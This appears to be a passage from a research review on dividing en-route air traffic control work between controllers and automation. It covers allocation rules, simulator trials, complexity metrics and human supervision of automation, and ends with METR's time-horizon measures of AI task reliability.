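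Veyrié and colleagues turn the first principle into specific conditions. The assistant may take a task only if it has no direct effect on aircraft separation, has limited consequences and remains visible and reversible. The task must also be unambiguously suitable given the surrounding traffic and communications. Eligible tasks include preparing a handover, assigning a standard arrival route and changing the code that identifies an aircraft on radar. The controller always detects and resolves conflicts, handles emergencies and gives any instructions to keep aircraft apart.

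An instruction's purpose determines which side of this boundary it falls on. The assistant may suggest a lower speed to smooth the flow of traffic, but not to keep two aircraft apart. It may suggest a direct route that shortens a conflict-free flight, but not one that resolves a conflict. The software therefore has to know the purpose of an instruction, as well as the task's name, to decide whether the assistant can take the task. This can be difficult because a controller may be delaying an instruction as part of a plan the software has no record of.

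CODA's mode rule has no equivalent to the principle about taking over too much work. It limits which kinds of tasks the assistant can take but not how many, whereas Verkade's allocator sets a minimum share of flights for the controller.

The assistant also can't take over tasks for any flight involved in a detected or suspected conflict. A possible conflict can raise the traffic score, which moves the assistant towards a stronger mode, but it also reduces the number of flights the assistant can work on. In very complex traffic, the assistant could therefore reach Proactive-Strong and have few tasks it is allowed to take over.

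## What happened when controllers shared traffic with automation

An allocation rule is only useful if controllers can work with the result. Researchers have studied shared control of traffic since at least 1994, when Vanderhaegen and colleagues considered delegating specific flights to automation. In 1997, Hilburn and colleagues examined how adaptive decision aids affect controllers' mental workload. But de Rooij found no extensive study that compared ways of dividing flights under realistic present-day conditions. Most of the evidence below comes from three Delft trials and one by the CODA project, all with professional controllers in simulators.

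### Six controllers who could reassign any flight

In *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) had six Maastricht controllers each handle the same 90 minutes of traffic, with 15 to 30 flights in the sector at a time. As a flight approached, the colour of its label suggested whether the controller or the automation should take it. Each controller saw suggestions from a different rule. Two rules used the flight's change of altitude, and two used the sector where it entered. The fifth suggested the controller for every flight, and the sixth suggested the automation. The controllers did not know which rule they had, and they could reassign any flight at any time.

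The automation kept its own flights apart by changing their altitude and brought them to their exit levels. It could not turn an aircraft or send it on a direct route, and it left the controller to resolve all conflicts between its flights and the controller's.

Only one of the six controllers tried to follow the suggestions. The rules that suggested opposite extremes led to almost the same division of traffic. The controller who was supposed to keep every flight gave the automation 80% of the flight time, and the one who was supposed to hand over every flight gave the automation 77%.

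The controllers looked instead at the surrounding traffic, the type of flight and what the automation could do. One kept a slow Beluga cargo aircraft, even though it stayed level throughout and a rule based on altitude changes would have classed it as easy. It was flying just above airspace that another centre controls, and the controller was worried about disturbing the traffic there.

Together, the controllers held flights for 23% of the total flight time but gave 51% of the instructions. They often took a flight, gave it an instruction such as a direct route, and handed it back, partly because the automation could not give direct routes. Of the flights that passed between controller and automation, 43% spent less than a minute with the controller. The share of flights a controller holds is therefore a poor guide to the share of the work. Workload ratings did not correlate significantly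 with the share of automated flights.

The controllers arrived with high trust in automation generally, but had very little trust in this system after ten minutes of training. By the end of the session they had regained most of that trust, and they said this was mainly because they had seen the automation perform well. Real traffic would test their trust much harder, because the simulation had no wind, the simulated pilots obeyed instantly, and the programmers had designed the automation to be perfect at its limited job.

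The controllers also said they paid much less attention to the automated flights, although they knew they were still responsible for them. An alert for a mixed conflict surprised one controller because the automated aircraft had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft" (automated flights were shown in blue). The controllers avoided all the other potential mixed conflicts in time.

The trial can't show which rule is best, because only one controller saw each rule and the controllers didn't have to follow them. It gives stronger evidence that controllers will ignore suggestions they find unhelpful.

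### Fourteen controllers with a fixed allocation

In the dissertation's last experiment, de Rooij removed the option of moving flights. Fourteen controllers licensed for the Brussels sectors handled the same 25 minutes of traffic twice, once under each of two rules. Half started with each rule.

The flow rule gave the automation all flights that changed altitude by less than 5,000 feet, plus all Amsterdam arrivals and departures. For the interaction rule, de Rooij simulated the flights' paths in advance. Two flights that would come within 10 miles of each other were meant to go to the same side, either the controller or the automation. Each rule gave the automation about half of the traffic. The automation could now give direct routes and warn the controller of mixed conflicts up to eight minutes ahead, but it still did not resolve them.

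The tool for checking how close two flights will come was active for an average of about 18 pairs per controller under either rule, so the interaction rule did not reduce checking overall. Most of these pairs were mixed under the flow rule, while the controller held both flights in a much larger share of them under the interaction rule. Every controller held both flights in at least as many pairs under the interaction rule as under the flow rule.

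The count includes both pairs that the automation flagged and pairs that controllers chose to check. Part of the shift may have occurred because there were fewer mixed conflicts to flag, not because controllers changed their habits. Either way, the rule seems to have done what de Rooij designed it to do.

Verkade's attempt to reduce mixed interactions failed in simulation, as described in the previous section. The results probably differ because de Rooij's rule could use the whole traffic sample before the run began, whereas Verkade's allocator assigns one flight at a time. A working control centre would not have de Rooij's advantage, because nobody knows 25 minutes ahead exactly which flights will interact.

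The controllers rated their workload every five minutes. Their ratings differed significantly between the two rules only at the last rating, when workload was higher under the flow rule. By then, a group of flights from London had arrived, all of which had to climb more than 5,000 feet, so the flow rule assigned them to the controller. In those last five minutes, controllers held 63% of the flights under the flow rule and 46% under the interaction rule. Workload may have been higher under the flow rule simply because controllers had more flights. Practice may also have contributed, because the difference in workload came entirely from the controllers who did the flow run first.

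In the first 20 minutes, when the shares were nearly equal, controllers gave an average of 41 altitude instructions under the interaction rule and 33 under the flow rule, but they did not rate their workload significantly higher under the interaction rule. De Rooij suggests that these instructions are so routine that they add little to the workload, whereas dealing with unfamiliar automation does add to it. If so, a score that measures complexity by the number of instructions, like Henderson and colleagues', could miss much of the work that sharing traffic creates.

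### Eight alerts with one main cause

Eight of the fourteen controllers had a conflict alert under the flow rule, and none did under the interaction rule. If alerts were equally likely under both rules, all eight would fall under the same rule less than 1% of the time. This looks like good evidence that the interaction rule is safer.

But the main cause was a single situation that de Rooij had accidentally built into the flow run. The automation brought Amsterdam arrivals down later than controllers do, which put them in the path of a westbound flight that the controller was handling. In real operations, a standing agreement requires these arrivals to reach 25,000 feet ten miles before the exit point, but the automation's rules did not include it. The six controllers who had no alert had steered their own flights around the area early. Under the interaction rule, the controllers handled the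 Amsterdam arrivals themselves, so the problem never arose.

All fourteen controllers therefore faced the same traffic problem. The result shows that this problem was hard to handle under the flow rule, but not how often dividing traffic by flow would create similar problems elsewhere. If the automation had followed the agreement, most of the difference would probably have disappeared.

The interaction rule was also more popular. Nine controllers preferred it, two preferred the flow rule and three had no preference. Among eleven people with a preference, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a real preference is only moderate. Five controllers disliked the flow rule a great deal, and none disliked the interaction rule that much. Most controllers had no preference between the two rules on safety. Several said that traffic is either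 safe or unsafe, and that both runs were unsafe because the automation gave instructions that current air traffic rules do not allow.

The choice of rule made little difference to efficiency. The aircraft in each run flew about 13,400 miles in total, and the two rules typically differed by 3 or 4 miles. Among flights that one rule gave to the controller and the other gave to the automation, the controller's route was noticeably longer in 109 cases and noticeably shorter in 18. Some of the longer routes were detours around the automation's Amsterdam arrivals, but in other cases the automation turned the aircraft towards its exit earlier than the controllers did.

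### Two controllers and a complexity score

Unlike the two Delft trials above, Verkade's used a complexity score for individual flights. Two Brussels controllers took part, and they could again reassign any flight. Each handled the same 25 minutes of traffic twice, once under each of two allocation rules. The complexity-only rule gave the controller every flight with five or more relevant flights and gave the automation the rest. The other rule gave most flights to whichever side already held more of their relevant flights. The controllers did not know how either rule worked.

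They reassigned between 30% and 67% of the flights:

| Controller and rule | Taken from automation | Handed to automation | Total reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First controller, complexity only | 12 of 37 | 24 of 33 | 51% |
| First controller, fewer mixed interactions | 4 of 24 | 15 of 40 | 30% |
| Second controller, complexity only | 24 of 40 | 23 of 30 | 67% |
| Second controller, fewer mixed interactions | 11 of 28 | 22 of 42 | 47% |

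The simulator crashed four minutes before the end of the first controller's second run, which is why that run has fewer flights.

The totals include flights that a controller had accepted before the allocator made its decision, and Verkade did not count these as reassigned, whatever happened to them later. The first controller's second run alone had 25 such flights. Leaving them out raises the four rates to 65%, 49%, 70% and 54%, and brings the two controllers' rates much closer together.

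Of the 135 reassignments, 84 were from the controller to the automation, and many of these happened because the difficult part of the flight was over. The first controller reported handing flights over after "solving the complex part of their flight path". The second did the same under the complexity-only rule, for example when a departure had reached its cruising level and had no remaining conflicts. The reassignments therefore don't show that the controllers disagreed with the allocator about half the time or more.

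The allocator scores a departure one minute before it enters the sector. At that point it may have seven relevant flights, because it still has to climb through their levels. Five minutes later it is flying level, the controller has solved its conflicts, and it is a basic flight. Giving it to the automation is then consistent with the idea behind the score. Of the flights the first controller received under the complexity-only rule, they had handed over about 40% within two minutes of the allocation and about 80% within 400 seconds.

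When the first controller took a flight from the automation, it was always within 80 seconds of the allocation, and so no later than 20 seconds after the flight entered the sector. The automation had hardly had time to do anything, so the controller probably disagreed with the assignment or distrusted the automation. The second controller took more than half of the automation's flights under the complexity-only rule, also mostly within two minutes. Some early handovers to the automation may have been disagreements too, because the second controller described passing on flights that needed little work from the start. Verkade did not record a reason for each reassignment, so the exact number of disagreements is unknown.

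The controllers' opinions are another reason not to treat the reassignment rate as a measure of acceptance. The second controller somewhat liked the complexity-only rule and found its choices more logical, but reassigned 67% of the flights under it. The same controller somewhat disliked the other rule and reassigned only 47%. Neither controller trusted either rule to make good assignments.

In both trials where controllers could move flights, they tended to do the difficult part of a flight themselves and leave the rest to the automation. This is closer to dividing functions than dividing flights, and Verkade suggests studying the division of functions as an alternative. It would suit automation that can't yet handle every kind of conflict.

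### Problems with the allocator and the filter

The controllers' habit of handing over flights they had finished with also disrupted the allocation. Under the rule for fewer mixed interactions, these handovers pushed the controllers' share of traffic below the 25% minimum, and the allocator then sent them new flights regardless of complexity. This step accounted for 15% of all assignments for the first controller and 7% for the second, but had hardly mattered in the simulation without controllers.

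Worse, the allocator ignored whether a controller had already accepted a flight. If a controller accepted one early and started working on it, the allocator could still give it to the automation a minute before it entered the sector. This happened to 21 flights over the four runs, 15 of them the first controller's. The first controller tried to enforce their own plans against the system and found the session demanding, while the second adapted to the automation's choices and had an easier time.

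The trial also tested the filter that counts relevant flights. The first controller stopped using it as a display aid after a few minutes because it hid some clear potential conflicts and showed flights that seemed irrelevant. The second found it useful overall, although it highlighted aircraft that were following each other tens of miles apart. Both wanted the allocator to give more weight to difficult interactions than to simple ones. This supports the objection that a plain count of relevant flights treats very different situations alike.

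Both controllers reported a lower workload in their second run, even though they had used the rules in opposite orders. The traffic was identical in both runs, so they may just have become familiar with it and with the automation. None of the three Delft trials included a run in which controllers handled all the traffic themselves, so the trials can't show whether sharing traffic reduces workload. The only hint that it does is that participants in the first trial felt the automation had lowered their workload somewhat.

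### The conflict that neither side resolved

The most dangerous moment in Verkade's trial happened in the first controller's run with the complexity-only rule. The controller accepted a KLM flight early and told it to descend to 25,000 feet. Shortly afterwards, the allocator gave the flight to the automation, which sent it directly to its exit point. The new heading took it towards another aircraft, which the controller was directing and which was climbing through the same levels.

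The conflict alert went off, but neither the controller nor the automation acted. The two aircraft lost separation for almost a minute and passed less than 1 mile apart at the same altitude. They kept less than 20% of the required distance, and on ICAO's scale anything below two thirds counts as more serious.

Briefly levelling off either aircraft would have resolved the conflict. It is unclear why the automation, which could change altitude, did not do this. It also had no way to alert the controller that it would not solve the conflict. Verkade had told both controllers that mixed conflicts were their responsibility, but they had seen the automation resolve conflicts during training. The controller may have been waiting to see what it would do, but Verkade does not know the real reason.

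The allocator had classed the KLM flight as basic, since this rule gives the automation only flights with fewer than five relevant flights. But even one other aircraft is enough for a collision. The low score also did not account for what the controller had planned for the flight. The danger came largely from the change of control, which the score does not measure.

There was one other loss of separation in the four runs, which Verkade did not consider dangerous.

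### CODA's trial in Madrid

The CODA project ran its final validation in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025, with four controllers. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025), a presentation by the project's leader, describes the set-up and the main results. Traffic built up gradually in one scenario, declined gradually in another, and had two sudden peaks in the third. The controllers spoke by radio to people playing the pilots, which made the work more realistic than in the Delft trials, where all instructions went by datalink.

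Veyrié and colleagues describe an assistant for support tasks, but for technical reasons the trial tested a prototype that allocated whole flights. At the lower level of autonomy, the prototype proposed flights for the automation, and the controller had to approve them. At the higher level, it assigned selected flights automatically, and the controller could take them back. The results are therefore better evidence about sharing flights than about the task-based assistant.

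Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, and less stress and fatigue, but no significant change in mental workload. Bonelli attributes the unchanged workload to the time it took to learn the system and the need to monitor the automation's flights. That monitoring is a problem for dividing flights, which is meant to free controllers from checking the machine's work. The controllers still found the allocation logical and efficient.

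CODA (2025) had announced in July that the validation showed improvements in workload as well as in stress and fatigue, a more favourable result than the presentation's. The announcement also covers a workshop and a smaller simulation, so the workload improvement may come from one of those. The presentation's result is more specific to the Madrid trial, and more believable because it is less flattering to the project.

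The system is supposed to act before a controller becomes overloaded, so it depends on predicting the controller's mental state. Its predictions of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate. Measuring the current state from brain activity worked reliably for all four states.

Bonelli also states that the system measurably reduced conflicts during peak traffic, but gives no numbers, so the reduction may have been no larger than the normal variation between four controllers. The presentation reports slight improvements in efficiency and no measurable effect on how much traffic could pass through the airspace.

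### Why the trials cannot measure safety

Losses of separation are too rare for trials of this size to show whether the automation affected them. In the US data that Murphy analysed, a sector with 20 aircraft had about one operational error every 264 hours. The three Delft trials together lasted about 22 hours, not counting training. If the simulated traffic had the same error rate, the trials would most likely have had no errors, whether or not the automation helped.

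Researchers would need to see roughly 45 errors without automation and 23 with it to have an 80% chance of detecting that automation had halved the error rate. At one error every 264 hours without automation, this would take about 12,000 hours of traffic under each condition. Heavier traffic would produce errors faster, but a few volunteers still could not come close to the required hours in an afternoon.

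Problems were much more frequent than this in the simulators. Verkade's controllers had two losses of separation in about an hour and a half. But the rate was this high mostly because of the trial's conditions, including unfamiliar automation, very little training and an allocator that took flights away from people who were working on them. Engineers could fix some of these faults, which would change the rate, so it can't be used to predict how many errors a finished system would cause.

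Small trials are much better at finding hazards than at measuring how common they are. A single run was enough to show that an allocator can take over a flight in the middle of a controller's plan, and that the controller and the automation can then both leave a conflict unresolved. A trial with fourteen controllers showed that automation that doesn't account for a local agreement can create conflicts that would not occur in normal operations. Verkade's simulations without controllers could not have found the first of these problems, because they had no controller to accept a flight early or wait for the automation to act.

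## How delegation changes the work left to people

No controller in the Delft trials handled traffic for more than about an hour and a half, which de Rooij acknowledges is too short for slow effects such as boredom to develop. Other effects begin as soon as the automation takes over its first flights, and a complexity score leaves them out if researchers calculate it as though one person still handled everything.

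### Half the flights but most of the effort

In the invented sector from earlier, 10 of the 20 flights an hour are basic and need one minute of attention each, while the others need four. Once automation handles the basic flights, the controller still has 40 of the original 50 minutes of work, and the controller's average flight takes 4 minutes instead of 2.5.

This matters most if managers respond by enlarging the sector. Maastricht hopes to use the workload that ARGOS saves to run larger or busier sectors with the same number of staff. The table shows what happens if the sector grows but the mix of flights stays the same:

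| Flights per hour | Controller's flights | Minutes of work | Minutes of work if the automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 24 | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| 40 | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Doubling the sector would give the controller 20 flights again, but they would take 80 minutes of work an hour, so a manager cannot set the sector's size by the number of flights alone. If the sector grew by just a fifth, an automation failure would fill the controller's entire hour. CODA's principle is that the assistant must not take over more work than the controller could safely take back. This would limit the size of the sector as well as the share of delegated flights.

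### Delegated flights still need attention

The 40-minute figure holds only if the controller can forget about the automation's flights. But those flights can conflict with the controller's own, and in the Delft trials the controller was responsible for resolving these mixed conflicts.

Twenty flights form 190 pairs. If the controller and the automation have ten flights each, 45 pairs belong entirely to the controller, 45 entirely to the automation, and 100 are mixed. Counting the mixed pairs, the controller is still responsible for 145 of the 190, or 76%. Even with only 4 of the 20 flights, the controller would be responsible for 37% of the pairs.

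Most of these pairs take little effort to check, because controllers can rule them out by glancing at the altitudes. An allocation rule can also keep interacting flights on the same side. Still, if checking takes half a minute per delegated flight, the saving in the 20-flight sector shrinks from 10 minutes to 5. TBX went wrong in the Cleveland simulation because controllers could ignore fewer of the corridor flights than its designers had assumed.

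Ignoring a delegated flight may also only postpone the effort of checking it. In de Rooij's experiment, ten controllers viewed simplified still pictures of traffic and first looked for conflicts among their own flights. One or two automated flights then appeared, and the controllers had to check the traffic again. The time this second check took depended mainly on the number of flights they had not seen before, and less on the total number in the sector. A delegated flight that the controller has never looked at is effectively new when it becomes a problem.

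Delegated flights can cause trouble even if the automation makes no mistakes. In de Rooij's last experiment, an automated flight did not climb when the automation instructed it to, and a yellow warning appeared in the flight's label. De Rooij reports that this surprised most of the fourteen controllers, although their responses were not formally measured. They could not immediately tell whether the automation, the pilot or the simulator was at fault.

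### Why the old weights no longer fit

Suppose an analyst fits the simplest possible score, which gives every aircraft the same weight, to the invented sector before delegation. Twenty flights take 50 minutes, so the weight is 2.5 minutes. After delegation, counting only the controller's ten flights gives 25 minutes, but the controller spends 45 minutes including the checks. An allocation rule using this figure might send the controller more flights. Counting all 20 flights gives 50 minutes, which is closer, but the score would still be 50 if the automation took 19 of them.

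A dynamic density score would probably do better, because it also has weights for features such as climbs and predicted conflicts, which are more common among difficult flights. But it has no weight for a delegated flight, a mixed pair or a change of control. More data from before delegation can't supply these weights, because none of the samples included delegated flights.

Researchers would have to collect new workload ratings while people and automation share the traffic. They might have to do so again whenever the allocation rule changes, because the rule determines which flights are left for the controller. TBX may provide a shortcut because it already distinguishes aircraft with datalink from those with only voice radio. Experts could add delegated flights as another type and then test their estimate against ratings.

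### What happens when people supervise automation

Delegation changes how much work is left to people and turns part of it into supervision. De Rooij draws on Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" from 1983. One irony is that designers automate what they can and leave people to step in when the machine fails, although people are bad at taking over a task they have not been doing.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people using an expert system that automated a navigation task. When the system failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with a poorer understanding of the situation. The loss of understanding depended heavily on how much control people had kept while using the system. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

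Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, found a similar pattern among experienced controllers. In their first experiment, a reliable aid for detecting conflicts improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. This is some of the most relevant evidence for an allocation rule, because it comes from professionals and compares automated with manual work. It also shows why a trial in which the automation never fails will make delegation look better than it is.

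Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, compared two degrees of automation. They gave 204 students three half-hour sessions of simulated air traffic control, with 30 conflicts in total. For half the students, the automation resolved conflicts by itself. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the students had to decide whether to act. Both versions failed on the same six conflicts.

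The students whose automation normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to deal with the ones it missed. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close about 3 miles in that time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved. Both groups had some automation, so the experiment compared more automation with less and did not test how students perform without any.

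It would be easy to conclude that people stay alert as long as they make the decisions. An experiment with 192 participants in a similar simulation suggests otherwise. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, let the automation fail only once:

| Automation provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with the first group |
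|---|---|---|
| Resolves conflicts | Resolving | – |
| Highlights and resolves conflicts | Only resolving | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlights and resolves conflicts | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
| Highlights conflicts | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |

The last group resolved every conflict by hand and still did worst. Bowden and colleagues think these participants relied too much on the highlighting when deciding where to look. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, the highlighting failed six times, so the students had more chances to learn not to rely on it. This may be why they did not miss more conflicts than the other group.

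To make automated flights easier to work with, De Rooij suggests fading them on the screen when they aren't relevant to any flight the controller is handling. But fading directs attention, as highlighting does, and the filter for relevant flights sometimes misses one. A controller who has learned to rely on the fading could overlook a relevant flight that the filter missed.

Some evidence counts against active control. In a simulator experiment from the 1970s, 15 professional pilots took longer to notice a failure in an axis they were controlling by hand than in one the autopilot controlled. People who are steering have less attention left to check whether the equipment works.

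### The case for keeping the difficult flights

Maastricht's plan should avoid many of these problems because controllers handle the difficult flights from the start and never have to take them over from the automation. De Rooij also cites research that people who stay involved notice failures better and are more satisfied with their work, and that satisfied controllers are more willing to accept new automation.

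When air traffic collapsed during the pandemic, controllers reported that their skills were deteriorating, and they had to spend more time in the simulator to stay proficient in heavy traffic. They were still working with real aircraft, but light traffic was evidently not enough practice for heavy traffic. Skills would probably deteriorate in a similar way if automation took the difficult flights and left controllers the basic ones. However, these were the controllers' own reports, and traffic of every kind had declined, so we can't tell from them how many difficult flights a controller needs to stay in practice.

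### The case for keeping some easy flights

A controller left with only difficult flights has fewer quiet moments. Griffiths and colleagues asked participants every three minutes to rate their workload and fatigue from 1 to 10. When a participant's workload was one point above their own average, the odds that they would resolve a conflict the automation had missed fell by a factor of 1.75. Someone who normally resolves 80% of such conflicts would then resolve about 70%. A one-point rise in fatigue reduced the odds by a factor of 1.40.

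If this also holds for professionals, giving controllers more difficult flights in the time that automation saves would make them worse at catching the automation's failures. The evidence is not yet firm, because an earlier study by the same group found no effect of workload. Managers could let controllers rest by shortening their sessions instead of giving them easy flights, but this would use up some of the staff time the automation was supposed to save.

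Trainees have a stronger reason to handle the basic flights. They learn on live traffic beside an experienced controller and have to start with flights they can manage. They also need repetition to learn the routine solutions that resolve most conflicts. A centre could let trainees work with the automation switched off, but it would then need sectors small enough for one person to handle all the traffic.

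Handling basic flights also helps controllers keep a picture of the traffic. A controller who has accepted a flight, spoken to the pilot and checked its route already knows about it when another aircraft has to climb through its level. If the automation has handled the flight from the start, the controller may not have noticed it, and unseen flights slowed controllers down in de Rooij's experiment. Rest breaks and simulator training cannot replace this knowledge, because it concerns the aircraft in the sector now.

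### Minimum shares

De Rooij argues that controllers should keep a minimum number of flights, because those who delegate almost everything may become bored or lose skill. Meeting that minimum would sometimes mean giving them basic flights that the automation could have handled, which reduces its benefit. Enlarging the sector would provide more difficult flights instead, but controllers may not be licensed for the additional airspace. De Rooij also wants a cap on the total number of flights, since any flight can have an emergency or an unusual pilot request, and several of these could coincide.

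Verkade's minimum share of 25% is a simple version of this idea, but it is based on the number of flights instead of the effort they take. In the invented sector, the minimum would be 5 of 20 flights, which would take the controller 5 minutes an hour if all five were basic and 20 minutes if none were. In a quiet sector with four flights, one flight would meet the minimum. The rule therefore guarantees the least work when traffic is light, which is when boredom is most likely. A minimum amount of estimated work would work better, though it would need the new weights described above.

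Nobody seems to have tested how large the minimum should be. Verkade varied it only in simulations without controllers, which can't show when a person stops paying attention.

### Giving tasks back from time to time

Another remedy is to return an automated task to the person at intervals. In a flight-simulation experiment, participants performed a tracking task and managed the fuel while automation monitored the engines, and they had to notice when the automation failed. In the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. In another group, only participants who had been performing poorly took it over. Everyone else left the monitoring to the automation throughout.

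All groups noticed few failures in their first 40 minutes with the automation. The two groups that then got the task back for ten minutes of manual work noticed significantly more failures afterward. This is a large benefit for a short interruption, but it was measured over only the next 40 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether such breaks preserve skills over months or years.

Flights are also harder to hand back to a person than engine gauges. A controller who receives a flight in the middle of the sector has to find out where it is going, what instructions the automation has already given it and which other aircraft affect it. The most dangerous conflict in Verkade's trial followed a handover in the other direction, from controller to automation. It would probably be safer to leave flights already in the sector with whoever is handling them and give the controller the next few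 basic flights as they arrive.

Veyrié and colleagues warn against treating adaptive automation as simply more help under high workload, because the controller must also remain able to supervise and intervene. CODA's assistant returns tasks when demand falls, so the controller normally has time for them. But when traffic is light enough to return tasks safely, controllers may not get to practise the skills they need at a peak. To keep those skills, they would still need regular simulator training or busy periods without the automation.

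De Rooij also suggests reversing the roles for difficult flights. The controller would first work out a solution, and the automation would suggest an alternative only if it was clearly better, such as a right turn that keeps the same separation as a left turn with less delay. De Rooij notes that controllers might come to depend on the machine to catch their mistakes. Bowden and colleagues' results are a reason to take this risk seriously, because the participants who missed the most were also doing the work themselves, with a tool that had been right every time until then.

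## How well complexity predicts the machine's errors

Researchers have hardly tested the assumption that flights that are easy for people are also easy for automation. In Verkade's simulations, even pairs of aircraft that the automation controlled sometimes set off alerts.

### Counting the manoeuvres an aircraft has left

Software that separates aircraft doesn't get tired, but it can run out of safe instructions to give. Aweiss, in *A Complexity Metric for Automated Separation*, builds a NASA complexity score on this idea, the Maneuver Option metric. Once a minute, software tests 16 simple manoeuvres for each aircraft against the expected paths of all the others over the next five minutes:

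| Option | Manoeuvres tested |
|---|---|
| Straight | Keep the heading, keep the level |
| Left turn | 15 and 30 degrees |
| Right turn | 15 and 30 degrees |
| Climb | 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 feet |
| Descent | 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 feet |

An option counts as available only if every manoeuvre in it is free of conflicts. If a right turn of 15 degrees is safe but one of 30 degrees is not, the aircraft has no right-turn option. A region's complexity can be measured by either the number of aircraft with no options or the average number of options per aircraft, where a lower average means higher complexity.

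Aweiss tried the metric on six hours of recorded traffic from busy periods on three days at the Fort Worth centre. With each aircraft counted once a minute, all five options were available in 90% of cases and none in 0.12%, or 113 cases. In 48 of those 113 cases, the aircraft was merging into or crossing a stream of arrivals, which was the most common situation.

Aweiss compared the metric with the aircraft count and found correlations of only 0.01 to 0.24. In one arrival sector, a 15-minute period with an average of eight aircraft had no boxed-in cases, while a later period with an average of five aircraft had eight such cases. However, the average number of options stayed close to 5 throughout, so a high correlation was unlikely. The aircraft count might matter more in much heavier traffic.

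The metric is also very strict. One blocked manoeuvre rules out a whole option, so an aircraft with no options could still have as many as 11 safe manoeuvres out of 16.

The sectors with the most boxed-in aircraft were arrival and departure sectors, which are also known to be among the hardest for controllers. People and software may have trouble in the same places, where aircraft merge and change altitude. The comparison is rough, and Aweiss didn't test whether automation loses separation more often when options run out. Aweiss says the metric needs that test to be useful.

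The main advantage of measuring complexity by the available solutions is that the result depends on what the machine can do. At Fort Worth, 69% of the cases in which an aircraft lacked an option involved a climb or descent. Automation like Verkade's, which could only change altitude, would run out of solutions sooner than software that can also turn aircraft, but a count of relevant flights would be the same for both.

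### Measuring difficulty by human time

There is much more data on errors for AI systems, though none of the data below comes from air traffic control. The best-known measure of a task's difficulty is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses this measure to calculate a "time horizon", the task length at which a system succeeds in half its attempts.

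Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, and the longest take around 30 hours. The researchers timed professionals on most of the tasks and averaged the successful attempts. They then had 13 AI systems attempt each task about eight times and fitted this curve to each system's results:

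chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^β]

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the system's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2. The fitted h and β are the values that best match the successes and failures.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system in the study, had a horizon of 59 minutes but reached 80% success only on tasks of about 15 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 1, which makes the odds of success h divided by t. For a 15-minute task, the odds are 59 to 15, or about 4 to 1.

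### How well human time predicts success

The logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success between tasks (R² = 0.83), far higher than the 0.16 for controllers' ratings of single flights. But averaging raised this figure, as it did Murphy's 0.989 for operational errors. Each task's success rate averages about eight attempts by each of 13 systems, which removes much of the randomness.

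The wide range of task lengths also raised the R². The longest tasks took people about 100,000 times as long as the shortest, so much of the R² comes from AI systems doing better on one-second tasks than on day-long ones. An allocation rule usually has to distinguish between tasks that are much closer in length.

Human completion time is less useful for predicting AI errors on tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. It rose much less from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in human time. A manager who lowered the limit for delegation from 25 minutes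 to 5 would keep many more tasks for people but avoid few extra errors.

An AI can also be much more reliable on some tasks than on others of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent solved about a third every time, failed another third every time and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate of about 50% was therefore not its chance of success on each task. A score that distinguished these groups, which the time a task takes a person can't do, would let a manager delegate the tasks the agent always solves.

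The measure also depends on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues used problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI systems' results were in line with the contractors' times. A repair that takes the regular maintainer 10 minutes might therefore count as a task of 50 minutes to 3 hours. A company that timed its own experts would delegate too much to AI.

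The estimates are uncertain even with the same group of people. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Their growth rate, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore more useful for showing that AI systems are improving than for setting a limit for delegation.

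### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues suspected that real work is harder for AI systems than its length suggests, so they rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation is novel, whether a resource can run out and whether the work needs real-time coordination. Each factor that applies adds one point. The total resembles a dynamic density score with equal weights, except that the researchers chose the factors because they expected them to be hard for AI systems.

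AI systems did worse on messy tasks than on tidy tasks of the same length. Each extra point on a simple messiness checklist lowered the average success rate by roughly 8%, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained.

However, the tasks averaged only 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so any prediction for such work goes beyond their data. En-route control would probably also score high, because it happens in real time and other people keep changing the situation.

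### Why a 50% horizon is not a limit for delegation

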